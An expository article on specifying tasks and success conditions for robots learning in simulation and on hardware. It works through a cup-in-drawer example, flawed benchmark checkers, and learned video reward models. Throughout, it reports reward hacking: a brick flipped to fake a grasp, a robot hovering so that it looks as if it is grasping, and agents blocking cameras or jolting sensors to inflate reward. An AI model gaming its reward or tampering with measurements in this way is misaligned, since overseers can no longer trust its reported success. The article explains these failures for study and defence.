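# Formal specification of tasks and rewards for agents acting in the physical world

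## Tasks, rewards and specifications: the background

Formal specification of tasks means stating, precisely enough for a computer to check, which sequences of events count as an agent doing what it was asked to do. The practice comes from software engineering, where engineers write down what a program must and must not do, then try to prove that it complies. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) trace how roboticists adopted these methods, first for controllers designed by hand and more recently for neural networks that learn to move a robot. They attribute this adoption partly to the limits of rewards and demonstrations, the usual ways of giving a learning robot its task, which provide no guarantees and work poorly for tasks that have several stages or extend over time.

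The definitions all use the same example, a household robot told to put the red cup in the middle drawer within five minutes and never come within half a metre of a person. A human helper would need no further instruction, but a learning algorithm works on numbers, so somebody has to turn the sentence into a rule that gives a number or a verdict for anything the robot might do.

### Decision processes and rewards

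The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the cup example, a state would record where the cup is, how far each drawer is open, the angles of the robot's joints, where the people are and, because of the deadline, how much time has passed. An action might be one second of motor commands. The transition probabilities cover everything the robot does not control, such as the cup slipping or a person walking in. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

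A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. With one-second steps, the five minutes allow a trajectory of 300 steps.

A reward function r(s, a) gives the agent a number at each step. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, usually discounting later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The simplest reward for the cup is 1 at the step when the cup arrives in the drawer, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung et al., 2026) used γ = 0.99 to train real robot arms. With that value and one step per second, a run that finishes after 60 seconds has a total of 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.547. The total is about 0.405 for a run that finishes after 90 seconds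 and about 0.049 for one that only just meets the deadline, although the instruction did not distinguish between the three.

The rule that the robot must never come within half a metre of a person is harder to express as a reward. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.05 for every second the robot spends too close to someone. If the direct route to the drawer passes too close to a person for two seconds and the detour adds half a minute, the direct route yields at least 0.547 − 0.10 = 0.447 and the detour yields 0.405. The best policy under this reward therefore breaks the rule, because the faster delivery outweighs the penalty. A much larger penalty would fix this case, but a robot that is still clumsy at deliveries could then learn to stand in a corner to avoid being penalised.

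### Stating the task and guiding the learner

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from logical formulas, that the trouble comes from using one set of numbers for both task specification (what the agent should accomplish) and reward shaping (which rewards will help it learn). In their example, the designer of a warehouse robot that carries boxes has to decide when to give rewards, how large to make them relative to the penalties for collisions, and how finely to grade progress. Each choice changes the robot's resulting behaviour.

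A reward of 1 on arrival states the cup task fairly well (leaving the people aside), but it gives the learner almost no guidance. A robot that begins with random movements will hardly ever open a drawer, grasp a cup and release it in the right place, so nearly every run scores 0. Designers usually address this by also rewarding progress. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 for every step in which the cup moves ten centimetres closer to the drawer, and the cup starts 1.2 metres away. Ignoring discounting, a run that carries the cup straight there scores 12 × 0.1 + 1 = 2.2. A run that moves the cup ten centimetres towards the drawer on one step and back on the next, for the full 300 steps, scores 150 × 0.1 = 15, so the robot scores higher by never delivering the cup.

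*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that a certain kind of addition to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. For example, let Φ be minus the distance in metres from the cup to the drawer. With γ = 1, bringing the cup ten centimetres closer adds 0.1 and taking it back subtracts 0.1, so swinging it to and fro earns nothing. The paper also proves that any other kind of addition may change the optimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the MDP. Additions of this form also preserve any mistakes in the original reward, such as too small a penalty for coming near people.

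### Specifications as functions of the whole run

A task specification in the strict sense does only the first job. It is a function φ that returns 1 if a trajectory counts as doing the task and 0 if it does not. For the cup, φ returns 1 if the cup is in the middle drawer at some step up to the 300th and the robot is at least half a metre from every person at every step up to then. The agent should now find the policy π that maximises the expected value of φ instead of the expected total reward. This expected value is the probability that a run of π satisfies the specification.

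Maximizing discounted reward and maximizing the probability of satisfaction can favor different policies. Suppose a hurried policy delivers the cup in 60 seconds but drops it in one run out of five, while a careful policy takes 90 seconds and never drops it. Neither goes near anyone. The hurried policy has the higher discounted reward, 0.8 × 0.547 = 0.438 against 0.405, but the careful policy has the higher probability of satisfaction, 1 against 0.8. A policy that always brushes past a person has a probability of satisfaction of 0, however fast it is.

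The function must take the whole trajectory as input because the final state may not show what matters. A robot that grazed someone after twenty seconds can leave the kitchen in the same state as one that kept its distance. Recent benchmarks contain many conditions that depend on the trajectory. One of the sixteen household tasks in *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is to pull a drawer out another five centimetres and push it back to where it was. A robot that does nothing fails, even though the drawer is in the correct final position. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 84 simulated tasks, includes reverse parking, where a correct final pose does not make up for crossing a forbidden boundary on the way. Yang, Li and colleagues also found that some environments built around a continuing reward did not define when a task was finished. For selected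 walking and flying tasks, they therefore wrote explicit completion conditions, under which surviving to the end of the run does not count as completion unless the instruction asked for it. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages with operators such as "eventually" and "always", can express such conditions compactly.

### Simulators and the ground-truth state

In the theory of reinforcement learning, the word "simulator" is used broadly for anything that offers the learner two operations: reset, which puts the system into a starting state, and step, which carries out an action and returns the next state. The learner is not given the transition probabilities and learns about them by calling these operations many times. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that the physical robot may serve as the simulator. In that case, a reset often requires a person to put objects back in place, such as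 a cup on a table.

In robotics the word usually means a physics program. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025), for example, computes rigid bodies, joints, contacts, cloth and camera images on graphics processors, and can run thousands of copies of one scene in parallel. User code can directly read and write the state of the simulation, which is stored in arrays with one entry per robot.

That access makes reward design look easy. A simulator holds the ground-truth state, the complete and exact state of the world it computes. A program can therefore check whether the cup is in the middle drawer by comparing the cup's coordinates with the drawer's, and can find the distance to a person by subtraction. In Stanford BEHAVIOR, the code for *grasp_goal*, a ready-made success condition for a simulated robot, fetches the target object from the scene by its name. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang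 and Xiang, 2026) used a task close to the running example, in which a simulated arm must put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close it. A checker tests the goal conditions against the simulator's state after every control step and ends the run at the first success.

The agent in that experiment, a general-purpose AI model, receives two camera images and the arm's own position readings, but never the coordinates of the objects or the checker's verdict. It can declare itself done, but this always counts as a failure, because the checker would already have stopped the run if the task were complete. The design separates the state that determines whether the bowl is in the drawer from the evidence the agent uses to guess whether it is. A robot in a real kitchen has only such evidence, and so does any program that computes its reward there.

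### How robots learn at present

Agents get most of their practice in simulation. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that data from real robots are scarce, expensive and tied to one setting. It also repeats the common warning that policies trained in simulation often perform worse on physical robots. Many groups now start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, and fine-tune it for their task. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes two ways to fine-tune such a model, by copying expert demonstrations or by reinforcement learning through interaction with an environment. *DreamPlan* (2026) reports that some methods let the policy practise in a learned model that predicts the results of its actions, instead of in a physics simulator.

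Fine-tuning on hardware has become fast. Dong and colleagues took a pretrained model, added 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, and trained it by reinforcement learning on real arms, with an operator stepping in to correct them. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, the arms succeeded in all 30 trials on each of eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg and potting a pool ball. Another recent approach skips robot training altogether. Espinola and colleagues had six frontier models steer a simulated arm directly, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, completed 44% of its runs. Yu and colleagues had the same model control two physical arms on household tasks, and it succeeded in 45.8% of trials.

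All these approaches need a definition of success. Reinforcement learning uses one in every run, in the reward. Imitation learning needs one when somebody decides which demonstrations are good enough to copy, and a model with no robot training still needs one to be scored.

### Three questions for any specification

Whatever form the definition takes, it faces three questions:

1. Is the condition the right one?
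2. Can it be measured?
3. Does the measurement hold up when an agent optimises it?

The condition is right only if it captures what the person giving the instruction meant. The φ above is satisfied even if the cup is inside the drawer for a single second, still in the gripper, and out again before the five minutes are over. It also does not specify whether the drawer should end up closed or the cup upright, or whether the half metre is measured from the robot's base or its fingertips. Yang and colleagues address one of these gaps in a task about setting down a white mug, with a checker that requires contact with the table and release by the gripper as well as the right position. Even a perfect simulator cannot close such gaps, because it only determines whether the condition as written holds. *AnyTask* (2025), a system that generates robot tasks automatically, asks a language model to write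 the success check and then rephrase the task description to match it, including the numbers. This makes the description and code agree, but does not show that either matches what a user would have asked for.

Simulation and hardware differ in how success can be measured. *RoboHiMan* (2025), another benchmark, has a task almost the same as the running example, in which a block goes in the top, middle or bottom drawer. It counts success when a proximity sensor inside the target drawer detects the block. Few kitchen drawers contain such a sensor, and a camera cannot see a cup in a closed drawer. The scoring rules in *WorldOracle* (2026), written for a judge that looks at images of drawers, therefore give no credit for an object inside a drawer unless the drawer is visibly open. Under these rules, a robot that puts the cup away and shuts the drawer has not shown the judge that the cup is inside.

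Yu and colleagues found the same difference when they built each of their tasks both in simulation and in the laboratory. In simulation, an automatic evaluator measured contact forces and, for the task of wiping a whiteboard, how much ink was left. In the laboratory, a person watched the videos and accepted boards that looked clean overall despite faint marks, although the written condition in both settings was that all the writing be gone.

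A measurement can also be good enough for scoring but poor for training. Dong and colleagues report that their hand-written success detectors were over 95% accurate, but that figure describes a particular collection of runs. Training changes which runs occur, favouring whatever the detector rewards, including any failures it mistakes for successes. The result is called reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward as written or measured without doing the task as intended. Dong and colleagues' detector for picking up a cube may be vulnerable to this. It checks for a raised gripper with partly closed fingers but not for the cube itself, so another object of about the same width would presumably pass.

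This did no visible harm in their experiments, since human observers judged the final trials and still counted 30 successes out of 30. But the conditions made the detector's job easier. Where the pretrained model was weak, demonstrations first raised its success rate to around 40% or more, so real successes were already common when reinforcement learning began. An operator was there to correct the arm, and no task took more than 35 minutes of robot data. A policy that starts from scratch and searches for days unsupervised would be a much harder test of the detector.

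## Why reward conditions written for a simulator fail on physical robots

In a simulator, the whole reward condition for the cup fits in about ten lines of code. The code below is illustrative and isn't from any particular simulator. It requires that the drawer end up closed and that the gripper let go of the cup, neither of which the spoken instruction specifies.

```python
def success(sim):
    cup      = sim.get("red_cup")
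    drawer   = sim.get("middle_drawer")
    inside   = drawer.interior.contains(cup.position)
    released = sim.contact_force("gripper", cup) == 0
    closed   = drawer.opening < 0.01              # metres
    in_time  = sim.clock <= 300                   # seconds
    clear    = sim.closest_person_so_far >= 0.5   # metres
    return inside and released and closed and in_time and clear
```

The physics program computes most of these values anyway to move the scene forward, so the function only has to look them up. A physical robot can use its clock for `in_time`, but somebody has to build a way to measure everything else.

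### The condition, line by line

In simulator code, such as the grasping code from Stanford BEHAVIOR, the call `sim.get("red_cup")` finds the right cup because whoever built the scene gave it that name. A physical robot's camera supplies only pixels, so a program has to decide which pixels belong to the cup, tell it from any other red cup on the counter, and recognise it again after someone has walked in front of the camera.

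To compute `inside`, the robot needs the cup's position to within a few centimetres. At that moment the gripper hides much of the cup, and the drawer front soon hides all of it. The robot can calculate where its fingers are from its joint angles and assume the cup is between them, but this assumption fails when the cup slips, which is when the check matters most.

The `released` condition reads the force between gripper and cup. A physical gripper reports its finger positions, usually its motor currents, and sometimes readings from touch pads. One shortcut is to count the cup as released once the robot has sent the command to open. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, found this shortcut in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, even though the simulator could have supplied the contact forces. The success checker for one RoboTwin task, placing an object on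 a stand, requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both gripper commands to be "open". Song and colleagues had the simulated arm carry a computer mouse over the stand, lift it and send the open command. The checker returned success on the next physics step and the run ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

A simulated drawer is a joint with a position, so a simulator can check `closed` by comparing two numbers. For a drawer-opening task, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer* similarly compares the joint position with a threshold and checks that the drawer has almost stopped moving. (The accompanying description puts the threshold at 90% open, but the code sets it at 75%.) An ordinary kitchen drawer has no joint sensor, and a one-centimetre gap is hard to see from most camera angles.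 The robot could instead test the drawer by touch. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer et al., 2024) cites earlier work in which a robot pulled at a door to check whether it had locked it. Testing a drawer this way takes time and opens the drawer if it was closed.

`clear` depends on where everyone in the room has been since the run began, including anyone behind the robot. If a person comes too close for one second and the robot misses it, `clear` stays wrong for the rest of the run.

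Simulated benchmarks also commonly call the success function after every step and end the run the first time it returns true. This can go wrong even with exact values. Song and colleagues found a block-stacking checker that returned success while the stack was toppling, and they fixed it by requiring the conditions to hold for one second. Measurement errors make the problem much worse. Suppose a camera-based check wrongly reports success on 1% of frames and runs once a second for five minutes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Requiring three positive frames in a row would cut this to about 0.03%. The actual benefit would be smaller because real errors are not independent. A shadow that causes a false success in one frame is usually still there in the next.

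### Conditions that are wrong even with the exact state

The reward in the best-known example would have failed even with better sensors. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produced one. They therefore added smaller rewards for earlier stages. The arm received 0.125 when its fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. They justified the height condition by saying that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

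While the designers were developing these rewards, the arm found another way to collect the grasping reward, by flipping the brick over. The code calculated the height from the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies this point as the underside, which rises when the brick turns over. The simulator reported the height correctly, but the designers were wrong to infer from it that the arm was holding the brick.

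Popov and colleagues found two other failures. In one, the arm learned grasps that earned the reward but were useless for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The final policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions, but only after they had noticed and overcome each failure. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller condition that also requires the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. A brick that the gripper is still holding in place would satisfy that condition too.

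Nine years later such mistakes are still common. Song and colleagues had a language model compare the instruction with the success checker for 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks and propose situations in which the two would conflict. A program then recreated each situation in the simulator and ran the unmodified checker, and a separate model judged the result from rendered images. They confirmed 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty defects made the checker accept a run that did not do what the instruction said, and 21 made it reject one that did. One checker for shaking a bottle returned success as soon as the bottle was 3 cm off the table. Another rejected a run in which the robot picked up two bottles as instructed, because the bottles were not at the centre of the table.

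These checkers had already passed a limited test. RoboTwin 2.0, for example, keeps a starting configuration only if a scripted expert's run from it passes the checker. This shows that the checker accepts one correct way of doing the task, but not how it handles the half-finished runs and unusual solutions that a learning robot often produces. When Song and colleagues repaired the defects and scored the same runs again, up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed. The count of 61 is probably low, since the language model proposed at most four situations per task.

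*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, describes a similar problem in one such system, OpenRUA. Its developers analysed the failed runs and found that about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

Rewards for partial progress give more room for error. In the ManiSkill drawer task, the robot earns up to 1 point per step for moving its gripper towards the handle. Once the drawer has opened by more than a thousandth of the required distance (about 0.3 mm for a drawer that slides 40 cm), the code raises this to 2 points wherever the gripper is. In a comment elsewhere in the same file, the developers warn that simulated cabinets sometimes move a little on their own, for reasons they had not found. If the drawer drifted far enough, the robot would earn the 2 points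 while still more than a metre and a half away. This may never have affected a trained policy, but seeing that it could requires reading two distant parts of the code carefully.

### Conditions that the sensors cannot settle

Even a condition that states exactly what the user meant may be impossible to compute from what the robot senses. Let o(s) be everything the robot's sensors have recorded by the time the world is in state s. Suppose the cup is in the drawer in state s₁ but not in state s₂, and both states give the same record, o(s₁) = o(s₂). Then no program that takes only the record as input can correctly determine whether the cup is in the drawer in both states. More training data and a larger network do not change this. The robot needs another sensor, or an action that makes the two records differ.

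Suppose a kitchen robot lowers a cup into a drawer, lets go and pushes the drawer shut. The cup may be in the drawer, or it may have slipped over the back into the cabinet while the gripper was blocking the camera's view. In both cases, the gripper is empty and the drawer is closed. The robot could tell which happened by opening the drawer again and looking.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies this gap between a robot's own record and the truth in two simulated two-arm tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg. Scripted controllers perform the tasks while the experimenters randomly vary the objects' position, orientation and friction, so that some runs fail for physical reasons. Each run gets a success flag based only on the robot's readings of its own body, a simple check that a real robot might run. It also gets a label for the true outcome, taken from the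 object's position in the simulator. On a physical robot, producing this second label would require extra equipment or a person watching. The dataset keeps only the runs that the flag reported as successes, so that the experimenters can study which sensors would reveal the failures among them.

### Measurements that stop working under training

A condition can also be correct and measurable at first, then stop being measurable because a robot is training on it. Suppose a program uses a camera above the counter to check whether the drawer is closed, and it is correct in 97% of a few hundred recorded runs. The robot never rested its forearm in front of the drawer in those runs. If the program wrongly reports a closed drawer 90% of the time when a forearm blocks the view, and a robot still learning to push the drawer shut succeeds 60% of the time, then blocking the view earns more reward than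 closing the drawer. Once the robot blocks the view by chance, training will favour that behaviour, which is a case of reward hacking.

In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people judged a simulated robot's attempts to grasp an object. The robot learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it was grasping the object.

Krakovna and colleagues add that designers usually assume the agent's actions cannot affect the specification itself. This holds in a sandboxed simulator, where no movement of the arm can alter the success function. On a physical robot, the specification depends on equipment in the same room, so the robot can change how its reward is calculated by jolting the camera, covering a touch pad or knocking a magnet off a drawer sensor. Even a simple agent can learn to do this, because ordinary trial and error will reinforce an accidental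 knock that increases its reward.

### Added sensors, vision systems and pixel tests

Roboticists were well aware of the measurement problem by 2020. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu et al., 2020) lists three ways earlier projects had obtained rewards: adding instruments to the environment, building a complete vision system to find objects, and writing task-specific rules that compute a reward from pixels.

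*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020), a review of several years of robot experiments at Google, describes two projects that used added measuring instruments. To teach a robot to open a door, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) measured the angles of the door and its handle with an inertial sensor. To teach a four-legged robot to walk, Haarnoja and colleagues (2019) measured its speed with motion capture, which tracks a moving body with external equipment. Such instruments give values nearly as good as a simulator's, but only for the objects fitted with them. In the kitchen, a switch could detect that the middle drawer is closed, but not whether the cup is inside or whether the other drawers are closed.

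Researchers can often remove the instruments after training, because a trained policy can run without its reward. Hu and colleagues cite Schenck and Fox (2017), who used thermal cameras to measure the liquid level while they trained a robot to pour using ordinary images. The instruments are therefore tolerable in a laboratory, but a robot that is supposed to keep learning in its owner's kitchen would still need them there.

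A vision system needs nothing attached to the objects, but someone has to build it for each kind of object. Zhu and colleagues cite the work of Nagabandi and colleagues (2019), who trained a robot hand to manipulate balls, as an example. Ibarz and colleagues point out that learning from images is attractive because nobody has to hand-design a perception system, yet computing the reward may require one. If engineers already have a program that reliably locates the cup and the drawer, they could also give its output to the policy.

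Pixel rules are the solution that takes the least work. Kalashnikov and colleagues (2018) used one to train robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. They judged whether a grasp had succeeded by checking the position of the gripper's fingers and comparing images with and without the grasped object. Seven robots collected over 500,000 attempts this way, and the policy eventually succeeded in 96% of its grasps on objects it had never seen. At ten seconds per attempt, a person would have needed nearly 1,400 hours to label them all.

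The rule worked because any object would do. It would not distinguish a red cup from a blue one, and "something is in the gripper" is a much simpler condition than "the cup is in the drawer". Such rules are also sensitive to conditions unrelated to the task. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ceiling lights in their laboratory switched off automatically for part of the night, so the unattended robots recorded very dark images. They also caution that added instruments and simple heuristics may not work for every task a robot might need to learn.

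Since then, robots have come to learn movements much faster, but methods for defining success have improved less. Even the arms that Dong and colleagues trained within minutes relied on hand-written success detectors and an operator. Many groups now replace the hand-written rule with a learned model that judges images or video. In a test that Li and colleagues cite, the best of thirteen such detectors had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. AI agents can also write the detector code, which removes much of the labour. But Li and colleagues argue that trustworthy evidence of what robot programs do is still hard to obtain, even though the programs are now easy to write.

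### How much a camera-estimated reward costs

Hu and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between a reward taken from the simulator's state and the same reward estimated from cameras. Their paper is mainly about Scaffolder, a training method that lets a robot use sensors during training that it will not have afterwards. In their Blind Pick task, a simulated arm has to find and lift a block using only touch sensors in its fingers and readings of the gripper's position, speed and opening. During training it also has three low-resolution cameras, two fixed and one on the wrist. The reward combines a bonus for picking up the block with smaller amounts that depend on the distances between the gripper, the block and the goal position.

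In the original version, the program that calculates the reward reads the block's exact position from the simulator. For the comparison, Hu and colleagues had the program estimate the position from the block's colour in the camera images. The estimate became noisy whenever the gripper partly covered the block. They trained the robots on the estimated reward and scored the results with the true one.

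Scaffolder's return fell from about 300 to about 200. The other methods also got worse, and Hu and colleagues saw from the resulting behaviour that only Scaffolder could still pick up the block reliably. Part of the return comes from the distances, so the fall does not mean that Scaffolder grasped the block a third less often.

The conditions were also mild. The images were simulated and showed a single block, and the only source of noise that Hu and colleagues mention is the gripper covering the block. A real kitchen would add changing light, clutter and other objects of the same colour, so a camera-based reward for the cup might well reduce performance more. But colour matching is a crude way to find an object, and a modern vision model might recover much of the loss. One task is not enough to settle this. The comparison also depended on having the true reward for scoring. A team working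 only with hardware would have seen the estimated return but had no direct way to tell how far it differed from the true return.

### What the list of variables leaves out

The problems so far concern variables that appear in the condition, but a simulator also has a closed list of things that can vary. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreightFrankaCloseDrawer*, a simulated task in which a mobile robot arm has to close a drawer safely, gives the agent 57 numbers covering the positions and speeds of the joints, the drawer's position, the robot's own actions, and the relative positions of the robot, its hand and the handle. "Safely" means keeping a certain distance from the cabinet or closing the drawer from the side. None of the numbers represents people, liquids or scratches on the cabinet.

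The simulator behind such a task usually tracks more than it shows the agent, but it tracks only what somebody has modelled. If the red cup is modelled as an empty rigid object, nothing can spill from it. A policy that carries the cup upside down loses no reward, and a designer watching the simulated runs would see no reason to forbid it. In a real kitchen, the same policy would spill a cup of coffee, and the reward would include no penalty for the spill. It could also lack a penalty for pushing a plate off the counter with the robot's elbow or closing a drawer on a child's fingers, if the simulator did not model those events.

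The cup condition already has a variable for people, and designers can add others, but only for things they think of. Krakovna and colleagues write that false assumptions of this kind are usually "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Ibarz and colleagues recommend a force sensor at the end of the arm that stops the movement at any impact, which catches many collisions that nobody foresaw. The sensor does not detect spilled coffee, because the coffee exerts almost no force on the arm.

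### Resets and training without a person present

A simulator resets the scene between attempts with one function call. Someone training the cup task on hardware has to open the drawer, return the cup to the counter, close the drawer and wipe up any spills.

Ibarz and colleagues describe projects in which people had to reset the task by hand. Haarnoja and colleagues had to carry their walking robot back every time it reached the end of a five-metre track. In another project, a person kept returning a hockey puck to where the robot could hit it again. Both teams stopped after fewer than 1,000 attempts because their backs hurt. Some tasks, such as cutting food or welding, cannot be undone and need fresh material for each attempt.

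A robot can do the resetting. Nagabandi and colleagues had a second robot pick up the balls that the first one dropped, and the household robot could learn to take the cup back out of the drawer. But resetting is a second task that needs its own success condition (for the cup, "the cup is on the counter and the drawer is closed"), which raises the same measurement problems as the original task.

Zhu and colleagues tested learning without resets on a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a target position. When the learner received the object's exact position and the true reward, it needed about 200,000 steps of experience with resets and 500,000 without. When it had to learn from images without resets, it failed. Even when training seemed to succeed, the policies did badly in tests from other starting positions. The measured reward had looked good because the object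 stayed close to the target during training. Once the object had reached the target, there was little incentive to move it away, so training included little practice at bringing it back.

To fix this, they trained a second policy that moves the object into unfamiliar positions, and alternated it with the policy that does the task. They also replaced the hand-written reward with a classifier trained on pictures of the finished task. With some further changes, a physical hand running unattended learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target angle in 17 hours, and to slide beads to within 2 cm of their target positions in 5 hours.

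This was an important demonstration, but it covered easy cases. Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the same project, acknowledge that the system was largely limited to a small workspace and fairly simple tasks. Unlike the cup, the valve and abacus beads used in the hardware tasks cannot roll off the table, and the task with a loose object ran only in simulation. If an unattended robot drops the cup behind the cabinet, it can spend the rest of the night practising without one. To avoid this, the robot needs one test for whether an attempt has succeeded and another for whether further attempts have become pointless.

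### Training in simulation and deploying without a reward

A policy could be trained in the simulator, where checking the reward condition takes one function call, and then copied to the robot. The robot wouldn't need to check the condition, because the reward is needed only during training and the finished policy just turns sensor readings into movements.

Much of robotics already trains policies in simulation and then runs them on physical robots. This is a good way to avoid physical resets and the need to measure rewards in the real world during training. Robots also cannot learn to fool a camera-based detector if none is used in training. Ibarz and colleagues report that four-legged robots learned agile gaits in simulation and then walked on hardware without any data from the real robot.

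Training a policy in simulation before moving it to a robot does not fix a faulty reward condition. If the condition taught an arm to flip a brick in simulation, the arm will try to flip the brick on a real table. Simulation training also can't supply what the simulator left out, so a policy trained without full cups has had no reason to keep one upright. Gupta and colleagues also object that a simulation never matches the world exactly, so better scores in simulation may not mean better performance on a robot. They add that building a new simulation for every task and room can become prohibitively expensive. That expense has probably fallen since 2020, because systems such as *AnyTask* can now generate simulated tasks automatically. The mismatch remains, and measuring it requires testing the policy on a physical robot.

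That test needs a definition of success. Ibarz and colleagues describe a grasping policy by James and colleagues (2019) that was trained entirely in simulation and succeeded in 70% of its grasps on real arms. Someone or something had to judge each of those grasps. A person can do this when there are few trials, which is how Yu and colleagues scored their laboratory runs, so the reply is nearly adequate for evaluation alone.

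A policy trained in simulation still needs rewards in the physical world if it has to adapt there. James and colleagues' policy improved from a 70% success rate to 91% after a further 5,000 grasps on real robots, and those grasps needed rewards. Earlier work had taken over 500,000 real grasps to reach that level, so simulation cut the number of rewarded attempts about a hundredfold. A policy may also have to adapt repeatedly. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on the gripper's fingers lowered one policy's success rate by 5% in as few as 800 grasps, and that a walking policy could stop working after a few weeks as the robot's hardware changed. A household robot would have to relearn in the kitchen, where there is no simulator state from which to compute rewards.

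Even when its policy is no longer learning, the household robot has to detect its own failures, because after each attempt it must decide whether to report that it has finished, try again or call for help. Ibarz and colleagues describe robots that passed every safety check in simulation but still occasionally misbehaved on hardware, where limits on force, power and acceleration then shut them down. Such limits can stop a robot that is about to damage itself or something nearby, but they do not trigger when it gently puts the wrong cup in the drawer. Suppose the robot succeeds in 91 of 100 deliveries, and its own check passes all of these and half of the failures. It will then report success about 95 times, and in four or five of those cases the red cup will not be in the middle drawer.

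## Learned models that judge success from video

A learned reward model does the job of the ten-line `success` function, but its inputs are a video of the run and the instruction in words instead of the function's variables. It returns a number. For the cup, a program might send it eight or ten frames from the kitchen camera with the words "put the red cup in the middle drawer", and get back 0.93. In some models this number is the probability that the run succeeded. In others it is a progress score, often one per frame, so 0.5 might mean the gripper has the cup but has not reached the drawer. Nobody has to locate the cup or choose a threshold for a closed drawer. But the success condition isn't written down, so the only way to find out which runs the model scores as successful is to test it.

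### From classifiers to general-purpose judges

Early models of this kind each judged success at one task. Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on examples of the desired outcome and used its output as the reward. Zhu and colleagues used a similar classifier to teach a robotic hand to turn a valve.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) learned rewards from human comparisons. People watched two short clips and picked the better one. A network assigned the clips total rewards R_A and R_B, and training adjusted it until exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) matched how often people preferred clip A. This method works for behaviour that people can recognise but not write down, but the network also learns their mistakes. In one example from this line of work, a simulated robot hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it. People approved of those clips, so a network that accurately predicted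 their approval rewarded the hovering.

By 2023, Du and colleagues were using vision-language models, networks pretrained on images and text, to detect success. In principle, a single such model can judge any task that can be described in a sentence. Two models built for robots in general followed in early 2026.

Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, because people recorded them for robots to copy, and a model trained only on successes learns little about when to give a low score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failures out of the successes in two ways. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off early. A vision-language model then checked each new label against a five-level scale, from 1 (no change that matters to the goal)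 to 5 (every requirement met). Adding human-scored runs from a public robot evaluation brought the total to 45,072 training examples. Without the artificial failures, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.845 to 1.450 levels.

The RoboRewardBench benchmark contains 2,831 examples with human-checked labels. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.665 levels. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh, at 0.906 levels.

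Lee and colleagues also used both models to give rewards to a physical robot arm. Training with RoboReward raised the success rate for pulling out a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person gave the rewards and 45% with Gemini. For placing a toy monkey on a towel, the rate rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% for the person and 10% for Gemini. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but most of the differences are large.

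Three of Gemini's verdicts help explain its poor results:

- The gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed. Gemini scored the run 5 out of 5.
- The robot pulled the drawer open. Gemini scored the run 2 out of 5.
- The robot held the monkey above the towel without putting it down. Gemini scored the run 5 out of 5.

When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the first video, it described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens next. The third error closely resembles one that Song and colleagues found in a hand-written checker, which accepted a computer mouse that was still in the gripper. Learned judges can therefore make the same mistakes as written conditions, but these mistakes can't be fixed by correcting a line of code.

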